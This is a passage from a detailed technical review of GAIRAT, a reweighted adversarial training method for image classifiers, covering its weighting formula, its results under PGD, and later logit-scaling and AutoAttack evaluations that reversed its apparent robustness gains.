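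Yu and colleagues reached a conclusion closer to GAIRAT's. They found that removing the training images whose current loss was small eliminated overfitting, but removing those with large loss did not. Most of the harm came from images whose loss had become small only after the learning rate fell.

Part of this conflict comes from the definitions. Liu and colleagues and Lee and colleagues rank images by their difficulty over a whole training run, whereas Yu and colleagues use the loss at a given moment. An image that the network memorises late in training is hard by the first measure but then has a small loss, so the two sides may be describing many of the same images. The definitions cannot explain the whole conflict, because Yu and colleagues still saw overfitting after removing the large-loss images at about epoch 100, when those should have included many of the hard images. The premise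 that guarded images cause robust overfitting is therefore disputed, and the evidence against giving hard images extra weight is fairly strong.

### Counting attack steps

GAIRAT needs an estimate of each image's distance to the boundary, and gets it from the PGD attack that adversarial training runs anyway. For each training image, the algorithm does the following:

1. It starts from the clean image and sets the geometry value $\kappa$ to zero.
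2. It checks whether the network classifies the current version of the image correctly. If so, it adds one to $\kappa$.
3. It takes one PGD step on the cross-entropy loss, and then repeats the check and the step until it has taken $K$ steps, normally ten.
4. It uses the final image for training and $\kappa$ to set the weight.

Counting the steps adds almost no computation, because PGD already computes the network's outputs at every step. An image that the network misclassifies before any attack usually has a $\kappa$ of 0. An image has a $\kappa$ of 10 if the network correctly classifies the clean version and the results of the first nine steps. The algorithm does not check the result of the tenth step before setting the weight, so this group includes both images that the network first misclassifies after the tenth step and images that survive the whole attack.

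Zhang, Zhu and colleagues describe $\kappa$ times the step size as an approximation of the distance to the boundary, but this can hold only for small $\kappa$. With their step size of 0.007 and limit of 0.031, a pixel that always moves in the same direction reaches the limit at the fifth step. After that, a higher $\kappa$ means that PGD took more steps to find an adversarial example inside the allowed range, not that the example was further away.

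The theory behind the method requires that the weights of correctly classified images never increase with distance from the boundary, but it leaves open how to weight misclassified images. Those just across the boundary could receive large weights, while those far on the wrong side might be outliers that training should ignore. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues give all misclassified images a large weight and do not try to identify outliers. A mislabelled image that the network never learns to fit will therefore keep its high weight throughout training. Liu and colleagues found ambiguous and incorrectly labelled images among the hardest in their datasets.

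### From step counts to weights

How to choose the best weights was an open question, and Zhang, Zhu and colleagues settled on a formula by trial:

$$w = \frac{1 + \tanh\left(\lambda + 5\left(1 - 2\kappa/K\right)\right)}{2}$$

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, rises smoothly from −1 to 1, so the weight lies between 0 and 1. With $K = 10$ the formula simplifies to

$$w = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2(\lambda + 5 - \kappa)}}$$

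The weight is one half at $\kappa = 5 + \lambda$, so lowering $\lambda$ by one moves the whole curve one step towards smaller $\kappa$, where images are easier to attack. With $\lambda = 0$, the setting in the main experiments, the weight is almost 1 at $\kappa = 0$, 0.5 at 5, 0.12 at 6 and 0.00005 at 10. With $\lambda = -1$, the weight at $\kappa = 6$ falls to 0.018. An infinite $\lambda$ gives every image a weight of 1, which is standard adversarial training.

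GAIRAT then divides each weight by the sum of the weights in the batch, the small group of images used for a single update. In a hypothetical batch of 128 images with $\lambda = 0$, half the images survive the attack to $\kappa = 10$, 24 have $\kappa = 0$, and there are ten at each of $\kappa = 2$, 4, 6 and 8. The last column gives each image's weight, scaled so that the average is one.

| $\kappa$ | Images | Raw weight | Share of total weight, standard AT | Share of total weight, GAIRAT | Weight per image |
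|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 0.99995 | 18.8% | 54.5% | 2.91 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.998 | 7.8% | 22.7% | 2.90 |
| 4 | 10 | 0.881 | 7.8% | 20.0% | 2.56 |
| 6 | 10 | 0.119 | 7.8% | 2.7% | 0.35 |
| 8 | 10 | 0.0025 | 7.8% | 0.06% | 0.007 |
| 10 | 64 | 0.00005 | 50.0% | 0.007% | 0.0001 |

The 64 guarded images together carry less than 0.01% of the weight, so GAIRAT nearly removes them from the update. The weight is almost flat for $\kappa$ from 0 to 4 and falls steeply between 4 and 7, so in practice the formula acts more like a filter that keeps images with $\kappa$ below about 5 than a gradual scale of importance. By a standard measure of effective sample size, the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights, this batch is equivalent to about 46 equally weighted images.

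Dividing by the batch total also makes an image's weight depend on the other images in the batch. If 127 images had a $\kappa$ of 10 and one had a $\kappa$ of 0, that one would get 99.4% of the weight. If all 128 had a $\kappa$ of 10, they would be weighted equally. As the network becomes more robust on its training images, each update can depend more on the few it still gets wrong.

Early in training the network has not yet learned a useful boundary, so $\kappa$ carries little information. GAIRAT therefore starts with a burn-in period in which all the weights equal one. In the main experiments this period lasted 60 of 120 epochs and ended when the learning rate first fell, which is about when robust overfitting normally begins. The weights took effect from then on.

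### Combining the weights with FAT, TRADES and MART

The same weights can be used in other forms of adversarial training. GAIR-FAT adds them to friendly adversarial training (FAT), which comes from *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (2020). FAT stops the PGD attack once the network misclassifies the image, or a few steps later, instead of always running all ten steps. This makes the training images less extreme, which helps clean accuracy. GAIR-FAT counts $\kappa$ up to the point where the attack stops, then applies the usual weight formula.

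GAIR-TRADES differs more from the original method. It counts $\kappa$ along the TRADES attack, which maximises the KL term instead of the cross-entropy. It weights the cross-entropy on the clean images and leaves the KL penalty unweighted, so the weights do not act directly on the loss of the attacked images as they do in GAIRAT. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues reason that the penalty uses no labels, so what the network learns from an attacked image depends heavily on its prediction for the clean one.

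They also tried the weights in two places in the MART loss. Multiplying the cross-entropy term by the weights, a variant they call GAIR-MART, improved on MART under PGD-20. Replacing MART's own factor on the KL penalty with the weights made little difference.

### Results against PGD

The main experiment compared four methods on CIFAR-10 with a WRN-32-10 and a perturbation limit of 0.031. The table gives medians over five random seeds, in per cent. The best checkpoint is the saved version of the network that scored highest under PGD-20, and the last checkpoint is from epoch 120.

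| Training | Clean, best | PGD-20, best | PGD+, best | Clean, last | PGD-20, last | PGD+, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard AT | 86.92 | 51.96 | 51.28 | 86.62 | 46.73 | 46.08 |
| FAT | 89.16 | 51.24 | 46.14 | 88.18 | 46.79 | 45.80 |
| GAIRAT | 85.75 | 57.81 | 55.61 | 85.49 | 53.76 | 50.32 |
| GAIR-FAT | 88.59 | 56.21 | 53.50 | 88.44 | 50.64 | 47.51 |

At the best checkpoint, GAIRAT was 5.9 points more accurate than standard adversarial training under PGD-20 and 4.3 points more accurate under PGD+, but 1.2 points less accurate on clean images. The standard deviation over GAIRAT's five runs was 0.54 points under PGD-20 and 0.61 under PGD+, so chance differences between runs cannot explain these leads. GAIR-FAT beat standard adversarial training on both clean and attacked images. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues took this as reason to doubt that accuracy and robustness must trade off,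 a question that was actively disputed at the time.

The figures give less support to the claim that GAIRAT relieves robust overfitting. Under PGD-20, standard adversarial training lost 5.2 points between its best and last checkpoints, and GAIRAT lost 4.1. Under PGD+, they lost 5.2 and 5.3 points respectively, so the decline was no smaller with the weights. GAIRAT ended higher than standard adversarial training mainly because its peak was higher. It also peaked later, at epoch 90 or 92, compared with 60 or 61 for standard adversarial training.

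The comparison for TRADES used a WRN-34-10 with $\lambda = -1$ and a burn-in period of 75 epochs. The last checkpoint is from epoch 100.

| Training | Clean, best | PGD-20, best | PGD+, best | Clean, last | PGD-20, last | PGD+, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 84.88 | 56.43 | 54.33 | 85.66 | 53.31 | 50.11 |
| GAIR-TRADES | 86.99 | 63.32 | 56.77 | 86.86 | 60.65 | 52.70 |

GAIR-TRADES had the highest robust accuracy in either comparison, 63.32%, but this figure depended heavily on the attack. Under PGD+, its lead over TRADES at the best checkpoint shrank from 6.9 points to 2.4, because GAIR-TRADES lost 6.6 points and TRADES lost 2.1. The same pattern appears more weakly in the WRN-32-10 results, where GAIRAT lost 2.2 points and standard adversarial training lost 0.7. PGD+ still maximizes the cross-entropy loss, so even a more thorough search on the same loss removed part of the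 advantage. Weighting was not the only possible reason for such a drop, since the best FAT checkpoints lost 5.1 points without any weights.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues chose the best checkpoint by evaluating the saved networks from epoch 59 or 75 up to epoch 100 with PGD-20 on the test images and keeping the one with the highest score. They used PGD-20 because PGD+ would have taken too much computation. Picking the highest of many scores on the test set inflates the result a little. They defended the practice by citing Rice and colleagues, who had found that robust accuracy follows the same course over the epochs on separate validation images as on test images. With 10,000 test images, the inflation should be far smaller than GAIRAT's lead, and the last checkpoints, which involve no such choice, show an even larger lead of 7.0 points. A more serious problem is that choosing by PGD-20 favours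 checkpoints that do well against PGD-20, whether or not they resist other attacks.

### Varying the weights and the burn-in period

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues also varied one part of the method at a time, mostly with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Lower values of $\lambda$, which concentrate the weight on fewer images, raised robust accuracy under PGD-20 and reduced clean accuracy. Every value they tried beat standard adversarial training under that attack. Shortening the burn-in period also raised robust accuracy and slightly reduced clean accuracy. A long burn-in brought only a slight gain in robustness but did not reduce clean accuracy.

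They also compared the tanh formula with two gentler ones. One is linear, $1 - \kappa/(K+1)$, and gives the most attackable images 11 times the weight of the most guarded. The other is a sigmoid, $1/(1+e^{-(\lambda + 5 - \kappa)})$ for ten steps, which has the same shape as the tanh formula but is half as steep and gives a ratio of about 150 at $\lambda = 0$. All three reduced clean accuracy by similar amounts, and the tanh formula, whose ratio is 22,000, had the highest robust accuracy under PGD-20.

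Across these results, the network does better against PGD-20 when training favours attackable images more strongly. One would expect this if the argument for GAIRAT were right, but also if the weights mainly made cross-entropy attacks less effective, as they seemed to do in the weighted minimax risk. Robust accuracy under PGD-20 alone isn't enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

GAIRAT had a lower error under PGD-20 than standard adversarial training with each of four learning-rate schedules and with a small eight-layer network. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, it improved both clean and robust accuracy, because standard adversarial training had begun to overfit on clean images as well.

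Experiments with FAT tested the crowding argument more directly. When FAT stopped its attacks soon after the network misclassified an image, the number of guarded images grew slowly and robust overfitting did not occur. Adding GAIRAT's weights then neither helped nor hurt. With longer attacks, FAT overfitted slightly and the weights helped. The gains thus appeared where the crowding argument implies they should, though again only under PGD-20.

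### Attacks with up to 100 steps

To check whether PGD-20 was too short to find adversarial examples, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues randomly picked one best and one last checkpoint for each of the four methods and attacked them with PGD of 10, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 steps. The step size was 2.5% of the perturbation limit, so 100 steps were enough to cross the allowed range and still move along its edge. Robust accuracy levelled off as the number of steps grew, and they concluded that the attacks had converged.

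The shortest attacks in this test were weak because, at that step size, ten steps can move a pixel by only a quarter of the perturbation limit and twenty steps by half. The evidence for convergence therefore comes from the runs of 40 steps or more, which make it unlikely that a longer attack of the same kind would have lowered the figures much. But all six attacks tried to maximize the cross-entropy loss, so their agreement is not evidence of robustness to an attack with a different loss. The paper mentions in passing that one such attack, CW, reduced robust accuracy in the ResNet-18 experiments to around 40% for both GAIRAT and standard adversarial training.

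## The logit-scaling attack on GAIRAT, March 2021

Apart from the brief CW test, the GAIRAT paper's attacks on GAIRAT differed only in their steps and starting points, and all computed the cross-entropy from the network's own logits. In March 2021, two months before the GAIRAT talk at ICLR, Hitaj and colleagues published a technical report in which they ran the same kind of attack but multiplied the logits by a constant before computing the loss. With a factor of 10, GAIRAT's robust accuracy under PGD-20 dropped by about ten points, and its seven-point lead over standard adversarial training became a deficit of about three.

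### How the attack works

The attacker chooses a positive factor $\alpha$ and runs PGD on the cross-entropy of the scaled logits:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left( x^t + \eta \, \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x \mathrm{CE}(\alpha z(x^t), y)\right) \right)$$

With $\alpha = 1$, this is ordinary PGD. The scaling affects only the search for a perturbation, because the attacker removes the factor after the last step and gives the resulting image to the original network.

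Multiplying all the logits by the same positive number keeps them in the same order, so it cannot change the predicted class. The scaled and unscaled networks therefore have exactly the same adversarial examples, and the scaling only changes how well the gradient guides PGD towards them. Any adversarial example the attack finds is within the usual perturbation limit and also fools the unmodified network, so it counts against the defence like any other.

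Hitaj and colleagues searched for the most damaging scaling factor between 0.01 and 100. Searching on test images is legitimate for an attack because every image that fools the network is a real failure, although tuning a defence this way would inflate its score. A fair comparison requires the same search on competing defences, and they also ran it on networks trained with standard adversarial training and with friendly adversarial training (FAT), which stops its training attacks early.

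Researchers had rescaled logits before, but by making them smaller. In support, the report cites Croce and Hein, who had attacked a CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and colleagues whose gradient was zero for almost every pixel value. PGD was ineffective until they divided the logits by a constant. *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) uses the same division on networks whose top logits are so far apart that the cross-entropy rounds to zero, although it found that aiming the attack at the second most likely class generally worked better. Those networks were too confident for the attack to work without such changes. Multiplying the logits by a factor above one is useful when they are close together, because it makes PGD concentrate on the nearest wrong class.

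### Which GAIRAT network they attacked

Hitaj and colleagues trained a WRN-32-10 with GAIRAT on CIFAR-10 alone and attacked it with a perturbation limit of 0.031. Both the architecture and the limit match GAIRAT's main experiments. The training data matters because their abstract compares their result with a much higher accuracy, 59% under AutoAttack, for a GAIRAT model trained with extra data.

That model is GAIR-RST, a WRN-28-10 trained with 500,000 additional images to which another network had assigned labels. *Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* gives its AutoAttack score as 59.64%. Its loss is quite different from GAIRAT's:

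$$\mathrm{CE}(x, y) + \beta \left\{ \omega \, \mathrm{KL}(\tilde{x}) + (1 - \omega) \, \mathrm{KL}(\tilde{x}_{\mathrm{CW}}) \right\}$$

Each KL term measures the difference between the predictions on the clean image and an attacked one. The image $\tilde{x}$ comes from PGD on cross-entropy and $\tilde{x}_{\mathrm{CW}}$ from the CW attack. The weight $\omega$ comes from the same tanh formula as in GAIRAT and lies between 0 and 1.

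The two coefficients always add up to one, so the penalty has the same total weight for every image. The weight decides only which attack the penalty mainly covers, PGD for attackable images and CW for guarded ones. GAIR-RST therefore drops GAIRAT's central idea, which is to give attackable images a larger total weight, and it trains on a second attack that GAIRAT never uses. Its score is also not much of an improvement on the 59.53% reached by the unweighted network of Carmon and colleagues, which was trained on the same extra images. The evaluation of GAIR-RST used a limit of 0.031, slightly smaller than the 8/255 used for their network.

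The 59.64% is thus weak evidence for the robustness of GAIRAT itself. It also doesn't contradict the logit-scaling result, although the abstract presents the two as opposites, because Hitaj and colleagues attacked a network trained on different data, with a different loss and without the CW attack.

### Results

The report's unscaled figures are identical to the published results for the last checkpoints. The table gives these figures and each method's lowest robust accuracy over the range of scaling factors, in per cent.

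| Training | PGD-20, unscaled | PGD+, unscaled | PGD-20, lowest | PGD+, lowest | Factor at the lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard AT | 46.73 | 46.08 | 46.73 | 46.08 | 1 |
| FAT | 46.79 | 45.80 | 46.79 | 45.80 | 1 |
| GAIRAT | 53.76 | 50.32 | 43.89 | 43.27 | 10 |

GAIRAT lost 9.9 points under PGD-20 and 7.1 under PGD+. (The abstract gives a slightly larger drop, from 55% to 44%.) For the other two methods, no other scaling factor did more damage than ordinary PGD. This contrast is the most informative part of the experiment, because a better attack that lowered all three figures equally would not have been evidence of a problem specific to GAIRAT.

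The scaled attack also needed much less computation than PGD+, which it outperformed. PGD+ takes 200 steps per image and left GAIRAT with 50.32% accuracy, while 20 steps with scaled logits left it with 43.89%. Extending the scaled attack to 200 steps lowered accuracy by only another 0.6 points, whereas without scaling the longer attack had lowered it by 3.4.

Hitaj and colleagues also cite a comment by GAIRAT's authors on OpenReview, the site that hosts ICLR's public reviews, that PGD with 200 finer steps had barely changed GAIRAT's score. This is compatible with the new result, since taking more, smaller steps does little if the loss gives a poor direction.

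### How far the comparison can be trusted

GAIRAT still classified more than 43% of the test images correctly under the worst scaling factor, while some of the defences in Croce and Hein's evaluation had dropped to zero. But its lead over standard adversarial training, which had been 7.0 points under PGD-20 and 4.2 under PGD+, became a deficit of 2.8 points under both attacks. Its published clean accuracy is also 1.1 points lower, so it has no gain there to offset the deficit.

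A weakness of the study is that it compares figures from different networks. GAIRAT's 53.76% and 50.32% are medians over five runs in the original paper, while the scaled figures come from the network that Hitaj and colleagues trained. The drop could partly reflect a worse training run, but this is unlikely to explain much of it, because the standard deviation over the original five runs was about 0.5 points under either attack, and the drops are at least fourteen times as large.

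The baselines raise more doubt. Hitaj and colleagues used publicly available networks for standard adversarial training and FAT, and took the unscaled figures for both from other papers. At a factor of 10, FAT's robust accuracy was 68–69%, compared with the 46–47% reported without scaling. Some increase is expected, because a large factor can stop PGD on correctly classified images, as Croce and Hein pointed out in 2019. If the true class leads by 5 logits, for example, a factor of 10 raises the lead to 50 and reduces the runner-up's probability to about $2 \times 10^{-22}$. But a difference of more than 20 points is large, and without an unscaled measurement on the same FAT network, we can't tell how much of it comes from the scaling and how much from a difference between the networks.

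The finding that GAIRAT lost its lead is more secure than the claim that it ended up below standard adversarial training, which rests on a gap of 2.8 points between networks from different sources. The report gives no spread over random seeds, and the spread under ordinary PGD may underestimate the spread under the logit-scaling attack. In *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training*, Kanai, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2022) trained a ResNet-18 with GAIRAT three times. The standard deviation of its robust accuracy was 0.4 points under PGD and about 1 point under the CW attack. If the spread under logit scaling is similar to that under CW, the 2.8-point deficit is probably real, but one trained network is not enough to establish it.

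Two choices in the comparison could also have changed the size of the gap. First, the published figures all come from last checkpoints, after robust overfitting had set in. Standard adversarial training had 51.28% accuracy under PGD+ at its best checkpoint, eight points above GAIRAT's scaled figure, but that comparison is uneven because Hitaj and colleagues give no scaled result for GAIRAT's best checkpoint. Second, the attack applied one scaling factor to the whole test set. An attacker could instead try every factor on each image and count the image as fooled if any worked, as AutoAttack does with its four attacks. Each network's accuracy would then stay the same or fall, but the separate figures don't show which network's would fall most.

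### The explanation and a later repetition

Hitaj and colleagues concluded that GAIRAT improves on standard adversarial training against ordinary PGD, but with the drawback of "biasing the model towards certain samples by re-scaling the loss". They thought this bias makes GAIRAT susceptible to attacks that scale the logits.

Weighting the loss and scaling the logits are less closely related than this suggests. GAIRAT multiplies an image's whole loss by a weight during training. If an attacker did the same, the gradient would keep its sign at every pixel, and PGD would take the same steps. Multiplying the logits changes the relative influence of the wrong classes on the gradient, so it can change the steps. Any connection must therefore come from the kind of network that weighted training produces, such as one with small differences between its logits. The experiment is consistent with this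 explanation but doesn't test it. Testing it directly would require training several networks with the same code and different values of $\lambda$, up to the infinite value that turns GAIRAT into standard adversarial training, and checking whether scaling does more damage when the weighting is stronger.

Kanai and colleagues repeated the attack with scaling factors of 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 on networks they had trained themselves, so they did not rely on borrowed baselines. The robust accuracy of both GAIRAT and MAIL, which sets its weights from predicted probabilities, tended to fall as the factor increased. Since the two methods measure closeness to the boundary differently, their shared weakness makes it more likely that the weighting is responsible, rather than GAIRAT's step counts.

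The paper that introduced SOVR also includes results showing that the logit-scaling attack can greatly overestimate robustness. SOVR is a defence that switches to a different loss for images with small logit margins. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, it had the lowest accuracy of any method under logit scaling, but this was still above the 49.4% it kept under AutoAttack. GAIRAT must therefore have kept more than 49.4% under logit scaling, although its accuracy under AutoAttack was over ten points below that figure. Ranking the defences by the logit-scaling attack alone would put GAIRAT ahead of SOVR, while AutoAttack puts it far behind.

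Kanai and colleagues concluded that logit scaling is not the worst-case attack. It may fall short because the attacker has to find a good factor, and a factor that suits an image with a small margin can stop PGD from working on an image with a large one. The attack has remained useful as an additional check, and *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) includes it among its tests for gradient masking. Hitaj and colleagues left open how their retrained GAIRAT network would perform under AutoAttack, three of whose four attacks don't depend on the scale of the logits the way cross-entropy does.

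## GAIRAT under margin attacks and AutoAttack

Later in 2021, Wang and colleagues reported the AutoAttack results missing from the logit-scaling study. They trained GAIRAT themselves as a baseline for their method, MAIL. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, GAIRAT's robust accuracy fell from 54.81% under PGD with 100 steps (PGD-100) to 33.35% under AutoAttack, which was 11.6 points below standard adversarial training. Two papers from 2023 found the same reversal, with GAIRAT trailing standard adversarial training by 7.6 to 15.0 points on CIFAR-10.

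### Changing the search and changing the loss

The table gives Wang and colleagues' averages over five runs on CIFAR-10, in per cent, with a perturbation limit of 8/255.

| Network | Training | Clean | PGD-100 | APGD, cross-entropy | CW | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Standard AT | 84.86 | 48.91 | 47.70 | 51.61 | 44.90 |
| ResNet-18 | GAIRAT | 83.22 | 54.81 | 50.95 | 39.86 | 33.35 |
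| WRN-32-10 | Standard AT | 87.80 | 49.43 | 49.12 | 53.38 | 48.46 |
| WRN-32-10 | GAIRAT | 86.30 | 58.74 | 55.64 | 45.57 | 40.30 |

PGD-100 and APGD have the same objective, maximising the cross-entropy, and differ only in how they search. APGD's momentum and adaptive step size lowered GAIRAT's accuracy by a further 3.9 points on ResNet-18 and 3.1 on the wider network, but GAIRAT still beat standard adversarial training by 3.3 and 6.5 points. The CW attack replaces the cross-entropy with the logit margin, and under it GAIRAT's accuracy was 15.0 and 13.2 points lower than under PGD-100. Standard adversarial training did better under CW than under PGD-100, so CW isn't simply a stronger attack.

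Beyond the drop under CW, AutoAttack lowered GAIRAT's accuracy by a further 6.5 points on ResNet-18 and 5.3 on WRN-32-10, compared with 6.7 and 4.9 for standard adversarial training. GAIRAT therefore trailed standard adversarial training by about as much under AutoAttack (11.6 and 8.2 points) as under CW (11.8 and 7.8). Almost all of the weakness specific to GAIRAT appeared once the attack used the margin loss, so a single run of PGD on that loss would have revealed it.

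The results in *Vulnerability-Aware Instance Reweighting For Adversarial Training* support the same point with a weaker search. Its CW attack is PGD on the margin loss, with only 20 steps, each the same size as those of PGD-100. A ResNet-18 trained with GAIRAT had 40.95% accuracy under CW, compared with 54.91% under PGD-100. With standard adversarial training, accuracy was 51.75% under CW and 51.58% under PGD-100.

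Yang, Kong and Kim (2023), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples*, ran AutoAttack's components one by one against a WRN-34-10 trained with GAIRAT. This allows a comparison in which the search stays the same and only the loss changes. The figures are averages over three runs on CIFAR-10:

| Clean | PGD-20 | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square | AutoAttack |
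|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85.44 | 67.27 | 63.14 | 46.48 | 49.35 | 55.19 | 46.41 |

Replacing PGD-20 with APGD on the same loss lowered GAIRAT's robust accuracy by 4.1 points. Switching APGD's loss from cross-entropy to DLR lowered it by another 16.7 points, but the same switch lowered the robust accuracy of ARoW, Yang and colleagues' own defence, by only 0.9 points. GAIRAT's robust accuracy under the full AutoAttack was only 0.07 points lower than under the DLR attack alone.

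### Black-box attacks

The 2023 paper on vulnerability-aware reweighting tested GAIRAT against the widest range of attacks. Its WRN-34-10 results on CIFAR-10 are averages over four runs:

| Attack | Standard AT | GAIRAT | GAIRAT's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 61.68 | 62.67 | +1.0 |
| PGD-100 | 54.45 | 57.09 | +2.6 |
| CW | 55.17 | 44.96 | −10.2 |
| FMN | 54.05 | 44.50 | −9.6 |
| Square | 60.12 | 51.97 | −8.2 |
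| SPSA | 61.05 | 52.15 | −8.9 |
| AutoAttack | 51.90 | 42.29 | −9.6 |
| MDE | 51.74 | 41.92 | −9.8 |

FGSM is a single-step attack on the cross-entropy loss. FMN, the fast minimum-norm attack, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the class, as FAB does. MDE, the margin decomposition ensemble, attacks the two terms of the margin loss both separately and together. GAIRAT led only under FGSM and PGD-100, the two attacks that use cross-entropy alone.

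On the network with standard adversarial training, the two black-box attacks, Square and SPSA, were weaker than PGD-100, as expected, and left accuracy 5.7 and 6.6 points higher. On GAIRAT, they left accuracy about five points lower than PGD-100 did. Black-box attacks succeeding more often than white-box attacks is one of the signs of gradient masking that Athalye and colleagues listed. The gap is larger on Yang and colleagues' network, which had 55.19% accuracy under Square and 67.27% under PGD-20.

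All three papers suggest that GAIRAT masks gradients. However, GAIRAT's accuracy was 44.96% under the white-box CW attack, well below its accuracy under either black-box attack, so the gradient of the margin loss was still useful for finding adversarial examples. If GAIRAT masks gradients, it must mainly mask those of the cross-entropy loss. The Square Attack result can't distinguish a misleading gradient from an unsuitable loss, because Square Attack also works by reducing the margin of the true class.

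Based on the black-box results, an attacker with no access to the weights would succeed on eight or nine more images per hundred against GAIRAT than against standard adversarial training.

### Other datasets

On harder datasets, GAIRAT fell behind even under PGD. The table combines percentages from the two 2023 papers. The first three rows come from *Vulnerability-Aware Instance Reweighting For Adversarial Training* and the last three from Yang and colleagues. PGD uses 100 steps in the first two rows and 20 in the others. Fashion-MNIST consists of small greyscale pictures of clothing.

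| Dataset and network | Clean, AT | Clean, GAIRAT | PGD, AT | PGD, GAIRAT | AutoAttack, AT | AutoAttack, GAIRAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 92.94 | 90.47 | 54.74 | 61.37 | 45.94 | 37.27 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 59.60 | 58.43 | 28.57 | 25.74 | 24.75 | 17.57 |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 48.79 | 46.09 | 23.96 | 17.21 | 18.06 | 12.92 |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 92.75 | 91.95 | 59.05 | 70.29 | 47.66 | 38.26 |
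| CIFAR-100, WRN-34-10 | 62.20 | 62.25 | 32.27 | 30.55 | 28.66 | 24.19 |
| Fashion-MNIST, ResNet-18 | 92.25 | 90.96 | 87.43 | 87.25 | 87.19 | 85.00 |

GAIRAT led under PGD only on SVHN, where Yang and colleagues measured an 11.2-point lead under PGD and a 9.4-point deficit under AutoAttack. Under PGD, it trailed by 1.7 to 2.8 points on CIFAR-100 and by 6.8 on Tiny ImageNet. The original GAIRAT experiments used CIFAR-10 and SVHN, the two datasets on which PGD results favour the method. A PGD test on CIFAR-100 would have raised doubts even without a new attack.

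Under AutoAttack, GAIRAT trails standard adversarial training by fewer points on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, but all the accuracies are lower on those two datasets. With a ResNet-18, standard adversarial training classified about 1.4 times as many attacked images correctly as GAIRAT on both, compared with about 1.5 times as many on CIFAR-10. The GAIRAT paper reported a gain in clean accuracy on SVHN, but GAIRAT's clean accuracy there was 2.5 points lower than that of standard adversarial training in one later paper and 0.8 points lower in the other.

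Wang and colleagues also found that GAIRAT trailed under PGD on CIFAR-100, and thought that the flaws of the step count might matter more on difficult tasks. Another possibility is that a network becomes robust on fewer images in such datasets, so those images crowd out the rest less and there is less reason to reweight. No experiment in these papers distinguishes between the two explanations.

The CIFAR-100 results for GAIRAT in Wang and colleagues' paper and the vulnerability-aware paper are probably not independent. Both papers report exactly 58.43% clean accuracy and 25.74% PGD accuracy, although one averages five runs and the other four, so it is safer to count the two results as one. On SVHN, the clean accuracies are also identical, but GAIRAT's accuracy under PGD-100 is 64.67% in the earlier paper and 61.37% in the later one. Neither paper explains the difference.

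### How much the figures vary

The pretrained network in the GAIRAT code repository is GAIR-RST, which has a different loss, so each group trained its own GAIRAT networks. The groups' CIFAR-10 results differ considerably. The last two columns compare GAIRAT with standard adversarial training results from the same paper.

| Source | Network | PGD | AutoAttack | Lead under PGD | Lead under AutoAttack |
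|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, main comparison | ResNet-18 | 54.81 | 33.35 | +5.9 | −11.6 |
| Wang and colleagues, comparison of weights | ResNet-18 | 54.14 | 36.32 | +5.2 | −8.6 |
| *Vulnerability-Aware Instance Reweighting For Adversarial Training* | ResNet-18 | 54.91 | 32.89 | +3.3 | −15.0 |
| Yang and colleagues | ResNet-18 | 64.89 | 41.35 | +11.4 | −8.0 |
| Wang and colleagues | WRN-32-10 | 58.74 | 40.30 | +9.3 | −8.2 |
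| *Vulnerability-Aware Instance Reweighting For Adversarial Training* | WRN-34-10 | 57.09 | 42.29 | +2.6 | −9.6 |
| Yang and colleagues | WRN-34-10 | 67.27 | 46.41 | +9.8 | −7.6 |

Wang and colleagues report two different AutoAttack figures, 33.35% and 36.32%, for what they describe as the same method on the same network. Both are averages of five runs with a standard deviation of 0.57 points, so the three-point gap is too large to be chance. Some setting must have differed between the two experiments, but they don't identify it.

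The largest deficit, 15.0 points, is wider than the one in Wang and colleagues' main comparison mainly because the baseline was stronger. Standard adversarial training scored three points higher under AutoAttack than in that comparison, while GAIRAT scored only half a point lower.

Yang and colleagues' PGD figures for GAIRAT are about ten points higher than everyone else's. One reason is that on CIFAR-10 they averaged the network's parameters over the later epochs (stochastic weight averaging), which reduces robust overfitting. When they tested this on standard adversarial training, accuracy rose by 3.4 points under PGD-20 and 2.6 under AutoAttack. A gain that size would explain only a third of the gap. They also kept the checkpoint that did best against ten-step PGD on the test images, which favours a method that is strong mainly against PGD. But their GAIRAT figure is also high on SVHN,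 where they didn't use weight averaging, so part of the difference remains unexplained.

Because of these differences, any single figure for GAIRAT's robustness could be off by several points. The overall pattern is much more reliable, because in all seven comparisons GAIRAT is ahead under PGD and at least 7.6 points behind under AutoAttack.

### GAIRAT's weights in TRADES and MART

Wang and colleagues also tested the step-count weights in TRADES and MART, again with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

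| Training | Clean | PGD-100 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 84.00 | 52.66 | 48.10 |
| GAIR-TRADES | 78.52 | 51.67 | 44.40 |
| MART | 82.28 | 53.50 | 48.40 |
| GAIR-MART | 84.45 | 53.16 | 46.00 |

The weights lowered accuracy under AutoAttack by 3.7 points in TRADES and 2.4 in MART, much less than in standard adversarial training. This is probably because both losses also contain unweighted terms, through which guarded images still influence training. In GAIRAT the weighted cross-entropy is the whole loss, so an image with a weight near zero has almost no influence.

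Neither combination improved accuracy under PGD. In the GAIRAT paper, by contrast, GAIR-TRADES beat TRADES on a WRN-34-10 both under PGD-20 and on clean images. In Wang and colleagues' test, GAIR-TRADES was 5.5 points less accurate than TRADES on clean images.

### The response in the GAIRAT paper

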